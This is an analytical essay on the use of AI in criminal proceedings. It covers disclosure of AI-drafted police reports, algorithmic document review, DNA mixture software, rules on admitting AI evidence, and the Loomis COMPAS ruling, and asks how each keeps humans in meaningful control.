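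Witnesses use these tools too. A judge halted a rape trial at Lewes because the complainant had used AI to help her prepare for court. The Court of Appeal allowed the prosecution's appeal and called on police chiefs, prosecutors and the committee that writes the procedural rules to regulate AI in criminal proceedings, the Law Society Gazette reports.

### What a label, a draft and a log reveal

American states have started to write such rules. California's Senate Bill 524, in force since January 2026, requires police reports written wholly or partly with AI to carry a disclosure, and the officer must sign to confirm that the facts are true. The department must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the final report, along with a record of who used the tool and which recordings were used to produce the report. A 2025 Utah law requires less, mainly a label and the author's certification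 that they checked the text.

Connecticut's chief prosecutor has imposed a moratorium on AI-written criminal reports until agencies have tested the software and agreed on rules. Mahony reports in *Conn. officials pause statewide LE usage of AI report-writing software* that the state's public defenders had earlier proposed a bill that would have required officers to sign every page and departments to keep every draft.

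These safeguards differ in what they allow somebody to reconstruct afterwards.

| Safeguard | What a lawyer can find out later | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Label | That AI wrote some of the text | Which parts, and what the officer changed |
| Signature | Who must answer for the text | Whether that person read it |
| First draft | Every change between the draft and the report | What the officer asked for, and whether the unchanged text is right |
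| Log of prompts | The officer's instructions and the material they uploaded | Whether the result is true |
| Source-by-source check | Which recording or document supports each claim | Relevant facts that the text leaves out |

In *Gibson*, the judge would have learned very little from a label. Comparing the statement with the interview might not have helped much either, because the statement drew on what the victim had said. It was the prompt that revealed what the officer had done. In the West Midlands, the prompt may have been an innocent question about Maccabi's past matches, and only checking the source would have exposed the mistake.

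First drafts can also show whether an officer is really reviewing them. Suppose a tool makes a serious mistake in one report in twenty, and the mistakes are independent. The chance that a hundred drafts in a row contain none is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. An officer who has signed a hundred drafts without changing a word has therefore almost certainly signed at least one with a serious mistake. A supervisor can discover this only if the department keeps the drafts.

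Early records matter even when no AI is involved. Cooke's inspectors could not establish what the Dutch police had told West Midlands Police in a video meeting, partly because nobody recorded the meeting and the officer who attended threw away his handwritten notes after turning them into an email.

None of the safeguards in the table preserves what the officer remembered before she saw the draft. A force could ask her to dictate a few sentences first, which would take a minute or two and give the defence something to compare with the report. Checking the draft would also be quicker if the software showed the matching time in the recording beside each sentence, much as the law students who reviewed default judgments could open the source page for each quotation. A sentence about a silent movement towards a waistband would have no support in the transcript, so the officer would know it had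 to come from her or from the video.

### Four million documents

The police collect far more than they use as evidence. In England and Wales, a disclosure officer lists the relevant material that the prosecution does not rely on, and the prosecution must give the defence anything that might reasonably weaken the prosecution's case or help the accused. The defence normally sees the list rather than all the material. If a helpful document is missing from the list, the defence may never know it exists.

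The government introduced the current guidance in 1996, when the material in a case often fitted into one box. The average fraud case now contains more than four million documents, according to official figures quoted in *Paint by Numbers, Disclosure by Algorithm* by the solicitor Eddison-Cook (2026). At fifty documents an hour, one person would need 80,000 hours, or more than forty years of full-time work, to read them. Reviewers therefore cannot realistically read everything carefully, and without AI they would mostly search for keywords and list large groups of documents unread.

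In technology-assisted review, lawyers mark a sample of documents as relevant or irrelevant. A model learns from their marks and ranks the remaining documents, and people read down the ranking to a cut-off. In one version, the model keeps learning from their decisions as they read. Newer tools use a language model that follows written instructions, so the results can change with the wording of the instructions.

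Overall accuracy is almost useless for judging whether a tool works for disclosure. If 2,000 of the four million documents would help the defence, a tool that rejected every document would be right 99.95% of the time and find none of them. The useful figure is the share of helpful documents that the tool misses. If a tool passes 40,000 documents to human readers, including 1,900 of the helpful ones, it has missed 5%. That is a good result by most standards, and the readers need only 800 hours. But 100 helpful documents remain among the 3,960,000 that nobody reads, and one of them may be an email that would have led to the defendant's acquittal.

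Reading a random sample of the rejected documents will probably not reveal the relevant documents that the tool missed, just as it would not find the alibi message on Keller's phone. The tool learned from what the prosecution's reviewers marked as relevant, so its misses are not random, and it is likely to do worst on documents that support a defence the reviewers never thought of. Human readers also miss things, and may miss more, but a tool repeats the same kind of mistake across all four million documents.

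### Approval without human review

On 14 July 2026 the British government announced its response to reviews by Jonathan Fisher and Sir Brian Leveson that covered disclosure. The disclosure code did not specify whether software could replace a person in reading the material. The government will amend it to allow AI to identify relevant material, flag what may meet the disclosure test and compile the lists. Eddison-Cook notes that prosecutors will have official approval for the first time to identify relevant and disclosable material without any human review. A month before the announcement, Murray had reportedly expressed doubts about such AI-made lists.

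Fisher had recommended that prosecutors in the Crown Court certify in each case that someone had configured the AI tool correctly and operated it competently. The government refused because its "operational partners" were worried about personal certification, and it will rely on organisation-level assurance instead. The worry has some basis, since an officer who has to certify software they do not understand could become the scapegoat when it fails. But a certificate could be limited to what the person knew and did: which tool they used, what instructions they gave it, where they set the cut-off and what they found when they sampled the rejected documents. Without a named person, tracing responsibility may lead only to an official who approved the tool for thousands of cases and knew nothing about this one.

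The government promises a cross-agency protocol covering human oversight and accountability, and it has included defence lawyers in the group that will discuss the changes. Eddison-Cook welcomes this but expects lawyers to meet the tools in live cases before the guidance is ready. PoliceAI also plans a national rollout in 2027 of tools that summarise material and prepare and check case files. Defence lawyers may then need to find out how a model was trained or prompted, which will be hardest for small firms that depend on legal aid.

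He mentions several ways to provide independent scrutiny, including a statutory regulator and a single expert for both sides who would explain to the court how the prosecution had used its tools. The expert could consider the particular case, which a regulator could rarely do, but would add a large cost to every case that needed one.

### Who decided what nobody would read?

A prosecutor who reads the 40,000 documents controls what happens to them but not to the other 3,960,000, because her decision would be the same whatever the unread documents contained. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, the process as a whole could still be under control if its design ensured that documents helpful to the defence usually reached her. The agency can test this by planting obviously helpful documents and counting how many reach her, much as a police force can test its reviewers.

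Somebody also has to choose the cut-off. If the readers stop after 20,000 documents instead of 40,000, they save 400 hours but perhaps miss another 200 helpful documents. This choice determines how much unfairness a trial will tolerate, but it may look like a software setting and be left to an analyst who has never applied the disclosure test. The prosecutor knows the test but may not know that there was a cut-off. To satisfy the tracing condition, either the analyst has to understand the test or the prosecutor has to understand the cut-off. In civil cases, the two sides can agree on these settings beforehand, and a criminal court could at least require the prosecution to state them.

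The accused can often help most, because they know what to look for. Leveson recommended that the defence be able to propose search terms for the unused material and see the results, with a judge deciding which terms to allow. The government has accepted this only "in principle" and has left the details for later. Such searches would help many defendants more than an explanation of the model. A bookkeeper accused of fraud may remember that her boss always called the false invoices "Friday paperwork". A prosecutor would not think to search for that phrase, but her lawyer could use it to find the emails in seconds.

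## AI results as proof at trial

A detective who treats an AI output as a lead can drop it as soon as an alibi checks out. When a prosecutor offers the same output as proof of guilt, several people share control over it. The prosecutor chooses to rely on it and should be able to show that the tool works. The judge decides whether to admit it as evidence. The defence looks for ways it could be wrong. Because the defendant has the strongest motive to look, contesting the output becomes part of meaningful human control at this stage.

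Software that interprets mixed DNA samples is a good example because courts have argued about it for years. Most of this software uses statistics rather than machine learning, so experts can explain the method, but defendants have still found it hard to challenge.

### What a likelihood ratio states

Suppose the petrol station robber leaned on the counter, and a swab from it contains DNA from three people. A laboratory examines about twenty places on the DNA where people differ. Everyone has two variants at each place, and each variant appears as a peak on a chart. An analyst can read one person's chart by eye, but three people's peaks overlap. If there is very little DNA, some variants leave no peak, and the chemistry adds small false peaks.

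The software considers many combinations of people who could have left the mixture and calculates how probable the observed peaks would be for each combination. It then reports a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA results if Keller contributed ÷ probability of the same results if an unknown person contributed instead

A ratio of 1,000 means that the results are 1,000 times more probable if Keller contributed. It does not mean that the odds are 1,000 to 1 that he did. Those odds also depend on the other evidence:

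odds after the DNA result = odds before it × likelihood ratio

If the police knew only that the robber was one of 10,001 local men, the odds that Keller was the robber would be 1 to 10,000 before the test. A ratio of 1,000 would raise them to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. A juror who heard "1,000 times more probable" might well think Keller was almost certainly the robber.

The ratio also doesn't explain how the DNA got there. Keller may have leaned on the counter that morning while he paid for petrol.

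### How two programs can disagree

The calculation depends on assumptions about how many people contributed DNA, how tall a peak must be before it counts, and how often variants go missing. Suppose that at one place on the DNA, three genetic types could explain the robber's share of the peaks. Two programs weight each type by how well it fits.

| Possible type | Share of the population | Weight in program A | Weight in program B |
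|---|---|---|---|
| Keller's type | 5% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Another type | 10% | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| A third type | 20% | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Each program calculates the likelihood ratio by dividing the weight of Keller's type by the average weight for a random person. In program A that average is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.08, so the ratio is 7.5. In program B the average is 0.095, and the ratio is about 3.2. The programs multiply the ratios from all the places, which increases the difference. If the same two ratios occurred at ten places, program A would report about 560 million and program B about 100,000, though neither contained a coding error.

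William Thompson, who studies forensic evidence, described a US federal case in 2023 in which the two leading programs, STRmix and TrueAllele, had analysed the same item. STRmix calculated that the results were 24 times more probable if the defendant had not contributed. TrueAllele's figure was between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the population used for comparison. Both results favoured the defendant, but 24 is modest support and 1.2 million is overwhelming. Thompson traced the gap to differences in the programs' models, thresholds for counting peaks and estimates of how much DNA each person had left.

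### Tests of admissibility

Under the *Daubert* criteria, a judge facing such a dispute considers whether researchers have tested the method and tried to refute it, whether it has been peer reviewed, what its error rates are, and whether specialists accept it. Raucci notes that Italy's Court of Cassation added further criteria in its 2010 *Cozzini* judgment, including the expert's independence and the rigour of the scientific debate. Independence also matters in testing DNA software. *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* (2024) cites a computer scientist's finding that no financially independent body had tested STRmix.

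A laboratory's own testing of a program can matter as much as the program's general reputation. In a New York murder case against Oral Hillary, TrueAllele gave an inconclusive result for DNA from under the victim's fingernail, while the STRmix result implicated Hillary. In 2016 the judge excluded the STRmix result because the state police laboratory had not validated STRmix for its own use, so he did not have to decide which program was right.

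American law applies these tests only to human experts, according to *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence*. A prosecutor who offers a machine's output without an expert need only show that it is relevant and authentic. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026), the judge who chairs that federal committee, gives the example of a witness who presents a face recognition result but merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works.

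Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would close this gap. Under the draft of May 2026, anyone who offers an AI output without an expert witness, where a human expert's opinion would have to pass the reliability tests, must establish that it:

- will help the judge or jury;
- rests on sufficient facts or data;
- comes from reliable principles and methods;
- reflects a reliable application of them to the case.

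They would also have to give the other side reasonable notice and, ordinarily, provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output, though not necessarily in front of the jury. The draft's explanatory note would have the judge ask whether the training data represent the relevant population, whether the system had been validated in similar circumstances and whether anyone independent of the developer had evaluated it. For Keller's face match, these questions would lead the judge to consider that the stills were blurred and taken at night.

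The rule may never take effect. The committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to seek comments on an earlier version, with the Department of Justice opposed, according to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Trial lawyers objected that the wording might cover location data and surveillance footage. Others feared that defendants and litigants with little money could not afford the experts. Some commenters saw no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

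In May 2026 the committee revised the text but decided not to republish it for comment yet. Any version would need more than three years to take effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). In October, experts advising the committee struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). By 3 November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).

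Some critics worried that the rule would make it easier to introduce AI evidence without an expert. The law professor Andrea Roth answered that "the status quo already allows this", as Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports. If she is right, delaying the rule hurts defendants, who in the meantime face such evidence under weaker tests.

### The computer is presumed right

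In England and Wales, courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*, explain how this came about. A 1984 statute allowed computer records as evidence only if there was no reason to think that misuse had made them inaccurate, and if the computer had been working properly or any fault had not affected them. Parliament repealed the provision in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, the official law reform body. The Commission expected that a defendant would need very little evidence to rebut the presumption, and it had in mind an older rule about simple devices such as breath-test machines.

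The Post Office scandal showed that this was too optimistic. Hundreds of sub-postmasters, who ran local branches, were wrongly prosecuted because an accounting system called Horizon showed money missing. They could not prove that Horizon was faulty because they had no access to its code or logs and could not afford experts. Only a large group lawsuit produced enough expert evidence for the High Court to find, in 2019, that defects in Horizon could cause unexplained discrepancies in branch accounts. Until then, the presumption had in practice required defendants to prove a fault that only the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, could investigate.

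The presumption also seems somewhat inconsistent with another English rule. *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* notes that if a machine's statement depends on information from a person, the prosecution must prove that the information was accurate. A prosecutor might therefore have to prove that Officer Brandt uploaded the right still, while the court presumed that the software compared it properly.

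The Ministry of Justice opened a review in January 2025 by calling for evidence on software in criminal proceedings. The presumption still applied when Lawal and colleagues replied that April. They wanted the prosecution to prove that the software was reliable, disclose its error reports, logs and records of updates, and defend the evidence at a hearing before trial. They also proposed three levels of scrutiny, with the lightest for regulated devices that follow fixed rules and the heaviest for complex probabilistic AI.

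The main practical argument for the presumption is that courts can't hear an expert on every timestamp, and the three levels address this. The proposal that the prosecution should prove the reliability of such evidence beyond reasonable doubt is less convincing, because the law requires that standard for guilt but not usually for each item of evidence that supports it. A DNA result that is probably reliable can properly add to a strong case, but it should not be the main basis for a conviction when the other evidence is weak.

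### The court's expert and a second machine

Ubertis relies on the court-appointed expert to make his conditions for meaningful human control workable. He does not regard this expert as a neutral authority, and Italian law puts the expert on the same level as the parties' consultants. The consultants should also be able to take part while the experts collect and prepare the evidence.

Early involvement is particularly useful for DNA software, because its results depend heavily on choices made before the trial. Keller's consultant could ask the court's expert to repeat the calculation with four contributors instead of three. If the likelihood ratio fell from 5 million to 50, the judge would learn that the evidence against Keller depended on a guess about how many people had touched the counter.

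When independently built systems disagree about the same evidence, Ubertis would consider using none of them. This works well if the prosecution wants to rely on one of the results. But in Thompson's federal case, it could have meant discarding both figures, even though both favoured the defendant. A court has good reason not to convict on either result when programs disagree, but their disagreement does little to justify excluding evidence that raises a doubt.

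A second program also can't correct mistakes made before either program started. If a technician contaminated the swab, both programs will analyse the contamination. If both analysts enter three contributors when there were four, both calculations will be wrong. Testing a second swab from the counter could be more useful than running a second program.

### Code, test data and trade secrets

An expert can do little without access to the program. Vendors often claim that their source code, the instructions that programmers write, is a trade secret. *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* argues that a defendant should still have access to the code when it matters to the case, because the vendor can protect its property through licence fees and civil lawsuits. Alternatively, a trusted third party could examine the program confidentially, which would spare the developer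 any financial harm.

Reading a program's code can reveal possible faults without showing whether one of them affected a particular defendant. In litigation over the Alcotest 7110, a breath-alcohol machine, an expert found 19,500 errors in the code and believed that nine of them could affect a reading. The court still allowed the reading, partly because he could not say with reasonable certainty that those errors had caused a false result in that case. However, it ordered changes to the program for future use.

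To test how much a result depends on the program's assumptions, the defence needs to run the program with different inputs. TrueAllele's vendor gives defendants restricted, temporary access without the source code, but an expert can still change an assumption and see how much the likelihood ratio changes. The defence should also receive the results of all earlier runs on the sample. If a laboratory ran its software five times and reported only the highest ratio, the records of the other four runs would be among the most useful documents in the case.

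Moore, Gill and colleagues (2025), mostly computer scientists, argue in *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the US Criminal Justice System* that publishing all code is neither necessary nor sufficient. They ask instead for a clear description of the method and for independent tests of whether a tool performs as its developers claim. They report that many forensic products have had no independent validation, and that independent studies eventually found important flaws in programs used for DNA evidence in thousands of cases. A judge who accepts the vendor's own studies may therefore be relying on the party with the most to lose from a bad result.

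### When nobody can reconstruct the basis

Sometimes nobody can provide the necessary information. Suppose the vendor of the face search has replaced its model and kept no copy of the old one, the training data or the records of the search. No expert could then repeat the comparison that produced Keller's name. Raucci argues that if nobody can recover either the criteria a system followed or the data it started from, the court must not use the result.

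He compares the system with a witness who repeats what somebody else said but cannot identify that person. Italian law bars such testimony, and he thinks it would be paradoxical to exempt the system because it drew on too many sources to trace. If it were exempted, the court would be accepting what he calls "blank" legal proof, which it must believe whatever the system puts in it.

Excluding an AI result could remove accurate evidence against a guilty person. But Keller can do nothing about a model that no longer exists, while the police and the vendor can avoid exclusion by keeping records, and the rule gives them a reason to do so.

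### *Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye*

The European Court of Human Rights generally leaves admissibility rules to national law and asks whether the trial as a whole was fair. Its leading judgment on digital evidence, *Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), concerned a defendant who could not properly test a decisive technical result, though the case did not involve AI.

A Turkish court convicted Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a teacher, of membership of an armed terrorist organisation and sentenced him to more than six years in prison. The decisive evidence was intelligence data that identified him as a user of ByLock, an encrypted messaging app. He denied using it, and asked for the raw data and an independent examination. There was good reason for an examination, since Turkish prosecutors acknowledged in December 2017 that other apps had redirected more than 11,000 phone numbers to ByLock's servers without the users'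 knowledge.

The European Court found Yalçınkaya's trial unfair because the Turkish courts had not made up for the disadvantage of withholding the raw data from him. They had given no reasons for withholding the data, had not answered his request for an independent examination and had not properly addressed his doubts about reliability. The Court did not find that the data about him were false, or that a defendant must always receive the raw data.

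It also criticised the Turkish courts for treating use of the app as almost automatic proof of membership of the organisation, including the necessary knowledge and intent. The European Court held that this violated the rule against punishment without law. A judge would make a comparable leap if she treated Keller's DNA on the counter as proof that he had robbed the petrol station.

A defendant facing a decisive AI output can use the judgment to demand either a real opportunity to test the output or a refusal that gives reasons and provides other safeguards. The judgment helps him much less if he receives the data but can't pay anyone to analyse them.

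### Can validation replace explanation?

Even with access to every file and a good expert, nobody can fully explain why a deep neural network produced a particular result. Moore and colleagues conclude that opaque, proprietary systems should play no part in criminal justice. Applied strictly, this view would exclude some tools even if they were more accurate than explainable ones. The opposing view is that a court needs to know how often a tool is wrong, and can learn this from tests without knowing how the tool works internally.

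Draft Rule 707 combines parts of both views. If nobody can explain the process, the judge should usually find that the party offering the output has not established the process's reliability. But that party may overcome this by showing, through an expert, how developers trained the system and that validation studies found a low error rate.

There are good reasons to rely on tests. Courts hear eyewitnesses every day, even though nobody can explain exactly what happens in an eyewitness's brain either. Researchers can run a face search on 10,000 pairs of photographs whose correct answers they know, which they can't do with an eyewitness. Such a study comes close to checking the tracking condition directly, because it measures how often the result changes when the person is somebody else.

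But the error rate for some kinds of photograph can be much higher than the average. Suppose the study finds 100 errors in 10,000 comparisons, a rate of 1%. Suppose also that 9,000 of the comparisons used sharp photographs and produced 10 of the errors, while the other 1,000 used blurred photographs and produced 90. The error rate for a blurred photograph like the one in Keller's case would then be 9%. Even a partial explanation of what the tool responds to makes the error rates more useful, because it may prompt Keller's lawyer to ask about blur.

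Likelihood ratios are harder to validate. A laboratory can mix DNA from volunteers and count how often a program wrongly includes someone, but it can't check a reported ratio against the correct one. Two DNA statisticians quoted in *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* point out that the ratio has "no underlying true value". It expresses uncertainty under a set of assumptions. A laboratory can still check many ratios together. Across its test mixtures, ratios of about 1,000 should occur about 1,000 times as often for people who contributed as for people who did not. This check would expose a program that regularly exaggerates, but for a judge to know whether 24 or 16.7 million was the better figure for one difficult sample, somebody would have to examine the assumptions.

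Validation is weakest when the correct answers are unknown. If a program rated the honesty of witnesses, researchers could test it on volunteers paid to lie. But they would seldom know who had lied in a real trial, where the stakes and the reasons for lying are different, so any error rate they offered a court would be largely a guess.

Validation can therefore replace a full explanation of a face match, provided that independent testers used comparable pictures and the defence can rerun the search. It can only partly replace one for a DNA ratio, and hardly at all for an honesty score. The tracing condition also requires a person who will answer for the result, and a low error rate does not provide one. *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* suggests that a human expert should have to vouch for any machine's result in a criminal case and should potentially be liable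 for injustices that its errors cause. Few experts would vouch for a face match under that rule without first finding out how the tool performs on blurred pictures.

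## Detention, verdict and sentence

A judge who has admitted a face match or a DNA result still has to use it to make a decision. At a bail hearing, she predicts what Keller will do. At the end of his trial, she decides what he did and, if she convicts him, what sentence he deserves. An AI output that helps with one of these decisions may be irrelevant to another.

### Three kinds of question

| Decision | Question | Reasons the judge must respond to | What an AI output can supply |
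|---|---|---|---|
| Detention | Will he flee, threaten a witness or offend again? | His ties, conduct and circumstances; whether something milder than custody would do; how much risk justifies jailing an unconvicted person | An estimate of how often similar people did these things |
| Verdict | Did he do it? | Evidence about this act by this person; any reasonable doubt | Single items of evidence, such as a match or a likelihood ratio |
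| Sentence | What does he deserve, and what else should the punishment achieve? | The seriousness of the crime, his blame and circumstances, public safety | A risk score, or a record of sentences in similar cases |

Detention is the decision best suited to statistics because it concerns the future. Suppose that 30 of every 100 people with Keller's score commit a crime if released. Detaining all 100 prevents those crimes but jails 70 people needlessly. A tool can estimate the 30, but whether preventing their crimes justifies jailing the other 70 is a moral and legal question. If the tool displays "detain" instead of "30%", someone has already answered that question. The tool's estimate also leaves out the fact that Keller's sister has offered him a room 200 kilometres from the cashier.

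A verdict needs a different kind of support. Suppose a camera films 100 prisoners in a yard from behind. Ninety-nine of them attack a guard and one stands aside. Each prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, yet few people think a court should convict him on the film alone. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher explained this in 2012 by pointing out that the evidence would be the same if he were the one who stood aside. This applies the tracking condition to proof. A risk score fails the condition as evidence of guilt, since Keller's score would be the same whether or not he had robbed the petrol station. Similarly, the AI Act's preamble says, according to Canzio in *AI Act e processo penale*, that people should be judged on what they actually did and not on behaviour predicted from a profile.

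No hidden fact would show that a four-year sentence is right and a five-year sentence is wrong. A program trained on past sentences can predict what judges usually give, which is useful for spotting an unusually harsh sentence. But if judges used to punish one group too severely, the program will predict overly severe sentences for that group.

### *State v. Loomis*

The best-known ruling on these questions is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and said he had only driven the car afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other counts but had them "read in", which let the judge take them into account.

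Before sentencing, the judge received a report on Loomis that included scores from COMPAS, a risk tool made by Northpointe. Three bars, each on a scale of one to ten, showed his risk of misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender went to prison, but the prosecutor used them to argue about the sentence.

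Judge Scott Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk assessment tools. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing and made three arguments. The first was that a defendant has a right to a sentence based on accurate information, but Northpointe kept its method secret as a trade secret. The justices answered that Loomis could check the information used to produce the score, because the report listed 21 questions with his answers, including 12 arrests, and he and the judge had seen the same copy. He could also argue that other facts showed the score to be wrong. This answer is weak because Loomis could confirm that the police had arrested him 12 times, but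 not how much, if at all, the twelfth arrest had raised his score.

He also argued that the score described a group rather than him. The state's corrections department admitted that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and failures under supervision would score medium or high for risk of violence without having committed a violent offence. The justices accepted that COMPAS identifies high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals. They held that a sentence is still individualized if the judge weighs the score along with other facts.

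Loomis's last objection was that COMPAS took account of his sex. The two sides disagreed about how it did so, because the method was secret. Loomis thought it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state thought it only compared men with other men. The justices held that using sex made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that Horne relied on sex in sentencing him.

A Wisconsin judge may consider a COMPAS score at sentencing but may not use it to decide whether to imprison somebody or for how long. The score also may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must name other factors that independently support the sentence. Loomis's sentence stood because Horne, the sentencing judge, had said he would have imposed the same one without the score.

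Every later report with a COMPAS score has to state these limits, and it has to warn the judge that:

- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores;
- the scores rest on group data and cannot identify a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
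- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change;
- its makers developed it for the corrections department, to help with treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

Two justices added their own opinions. Chief Justice Roggensack insisted that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also said that her colleagues had repeatedly asked both lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers, and that they had refused to let Northpointe file a brief, though in her view "the court needed all the help it could get."

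### Do the warnings give a judge control?

The warnings are the same in every report, which limits how much they can improve tracking. A judge learns that scores may be too high for minority defendants, but not whether this defendant's score is too high or by how much. She can only trust every score a little less. She will then reject more right scores as well as more wrong ones, which doesn't make her decisions respond any better to the facts.

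The requirement of independent factors is more promising, because it stops a judge from sending someone to prison on the score alone. But these factors are often not independent of the score. COMPAS scores depend largely on criminal history, and Judge Horne's other reasons included Loomis's history and his record under supervision. The same arrests probably counted twice, once directly and once through the score. A photo line-up that seems to confirm a facial recognition match has much the same flaw.

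Horne said the score had changed nothing. If he was right, the sentence rested on his other reasons and the score was superfluous. People are poor judges, however, of what they would have done without a piece of information. The researchers in Dane County could measure the score's effect by withholding it in half the cases, but an appeals court reviewing a single sentence has no such comparison.

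One of the limits also seems to conflict with the justices' decision to let judges use COMPAS to divert low-risk offenders from prison. Suppose two burglars have committed equally serious crimes, and the first scores 2 and gets treatment in the community while the second scores 9 and goes to prison. The score has then helped to determine who is imprisoned. The justices could reply that leniency towards the first man isn't severity towards the second, but that distinction would probably mean little to the second man.

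As for tracing, Horne gave his reasons in public and an appeals court could review them. But neither he nor the justices who reviewed his decision knew how the tool worked. Northpointe knew, but it did not have to answer to Loomis. Wisconsin's corrections department had adopted COMPAS throughout the state in 2012, and knew that the tool was not designed for sentencing. *Algorithmic Injustice* argues that the ruling failed to protect Loomis's right to due process. Of the ideas in the case, Abrahamson's would have strengthened human control the most, because having to explain a tool's weaknesses would soon show a judge whether she understood it.

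### What Italian law reserves to the magistrate

The Italian Parliament's *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* (2025), which took effect on 10 October 2025, instead lists the decisions a machine may not make. Under Article 15, whenever courts use AI, every decision on interpreting and applying the law, on assessing facts and evidence, and on the ruling itself is "always reserved" to the magistrate, a term that in Italy includes prosecutors. This rule covers detention, verdict and sentence. The justice ministry regulates the use of AI for organising court services, for simplifying judicial work and for administrative tasks. Until the EU's AI Act fully applies, any testing or use of AI in the ordinary courts also needs the ministry's authorisation.

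The government's first draft was stricter, allowing AI "exclusively" for organising and simplifying judicial work and for legal research. Galgani (2026), in *Il legislatore italiano dinanzi all'IA nel cd. "dominio Giustizia"*, welcomes the change, arguing that nobody can reliably separate supporting a decision from making one, and that a narrow permission would have led judges to hide their use of AI. On this reading, AI may help with almost anything as long as the magistrate remains accountable for the decision. Some Italian scholars still read Article 15 as keeping AI out of the core of judging, a view Galgani calls utopian.

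Article 15 settles who has the power to decide but says little about how to use it. It does not require a judge to record that she used AI or explain why she accepted the result. Article 14, on public offices, states that the human official remains solely responsible for any measure in which AI played a part, but Article 15 has no such provision. A draft decree of June 2026 would require the Italian police to document their review of AI outputs. If it becomes law in that form, a defence lawyer may be able to reconstruct how an officer checked a match, but not how the judge checked a summary. The general duty to give reasons partly fills this gap, provided the reasons are the judge's own.

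Galgani doubts that an individual judge can supervise a tool without basic information about it, and mentions a proposal for specialised bodies to test tools and monitor their use. That would strengthen tracing, because somebody with technical knowledge would have to justify each tool. But the choice of body matters for judicial independence. Italy has given the task to the justice ministry and two government agencies, with no formal role for the judges' own governing council, so the executive chooses the software that judges use in their reasoning. De Robbio (2026), in *L'intelligenza artificiale e il lavoro del giudice*, also worries about what combining AI with pressure on judges to produce more would do to their independence.

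### Assistance and ancillary tasks

The AI Act is meant to draw the line that Galgani thinks nobody can maintain. Its high-risk category covers tools that help judges with facts and law, but not ancillary tasks such as removing names from judgments before publication. The preamble says that AI may support judges but not replace them, and that the final decision must remain a human activity.

Galgani reports that, under draft guidelines the European Commission published in May 2026, software that only transcribes a hearing falls outside the high-risk category. If it can also summarise the hearing or pick out the main arguments, it performs the kind of analysis that belongs to judging. The distinction is sensible, because a busy judge will not read what the summary leaves out. But the same program may do both, and adding a single feature would change its legal category.

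One of the Act's exemptions covers systems that improve the result of a completed human activity, and it is more useful for control than it looks. If a judge writes her reasons and a program then corrects the style, the exemption may apply. It would not apply if the program wrote the reasons and the judge corrected the style, even if the two judgments were identical. Writing the reasons requires the judge to work out why the evidence is sufficient, which she may never do if she only corrects the program's draft.

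UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, published non-binding guidelines for courts in December 2025. Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* describes 15 principles, with recommendations for court authorities and for individual judges. Rath (2025) reports that, under the guidelines, judges should not delegate any part of their mandate to AI. This is broader than the AI Act's focus on the final decision, since a judge's mandate also includes weighing the evidence and giving reasons.

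The Supreme Court of Victoria, in Australia, is stricter about drafting. Its guidelines, quoted in the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI*, state that AI is "not presently used" for making decisions or preparing reasons, because it does not engage in a reasoning process, or in a process specific to the case before the court. This may be the wrong basis for the rule, since current models can work through a legal problem using the particular facts they are given, and many people would call that reasoning. A rule based on what machines cannot do becomes harder to defend with each new model. It would be safer to say that the parties are entitled to the judge's own reasoning, however good the machine's may be.

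If Keller's judge wanted a program to draft her reasons, the AI Act would allow it, and the high-risk duties would apply from December 2027. Italian law would probably allow it too, if the ministry had authorised the program and she made the decision. In Victoria she would have to write the reasons herself.

### When the judge edits a draft

In October 2025 an appeals court in Esquel, Argentina, annulled a robbery conviction because the trial judge had left a chatbot's message in the judgment. The message described a section as re-edited and ready to copy and paste. The appeals court could not trace how the judge had reached his conclusions, and ordered a new trial before another judge.

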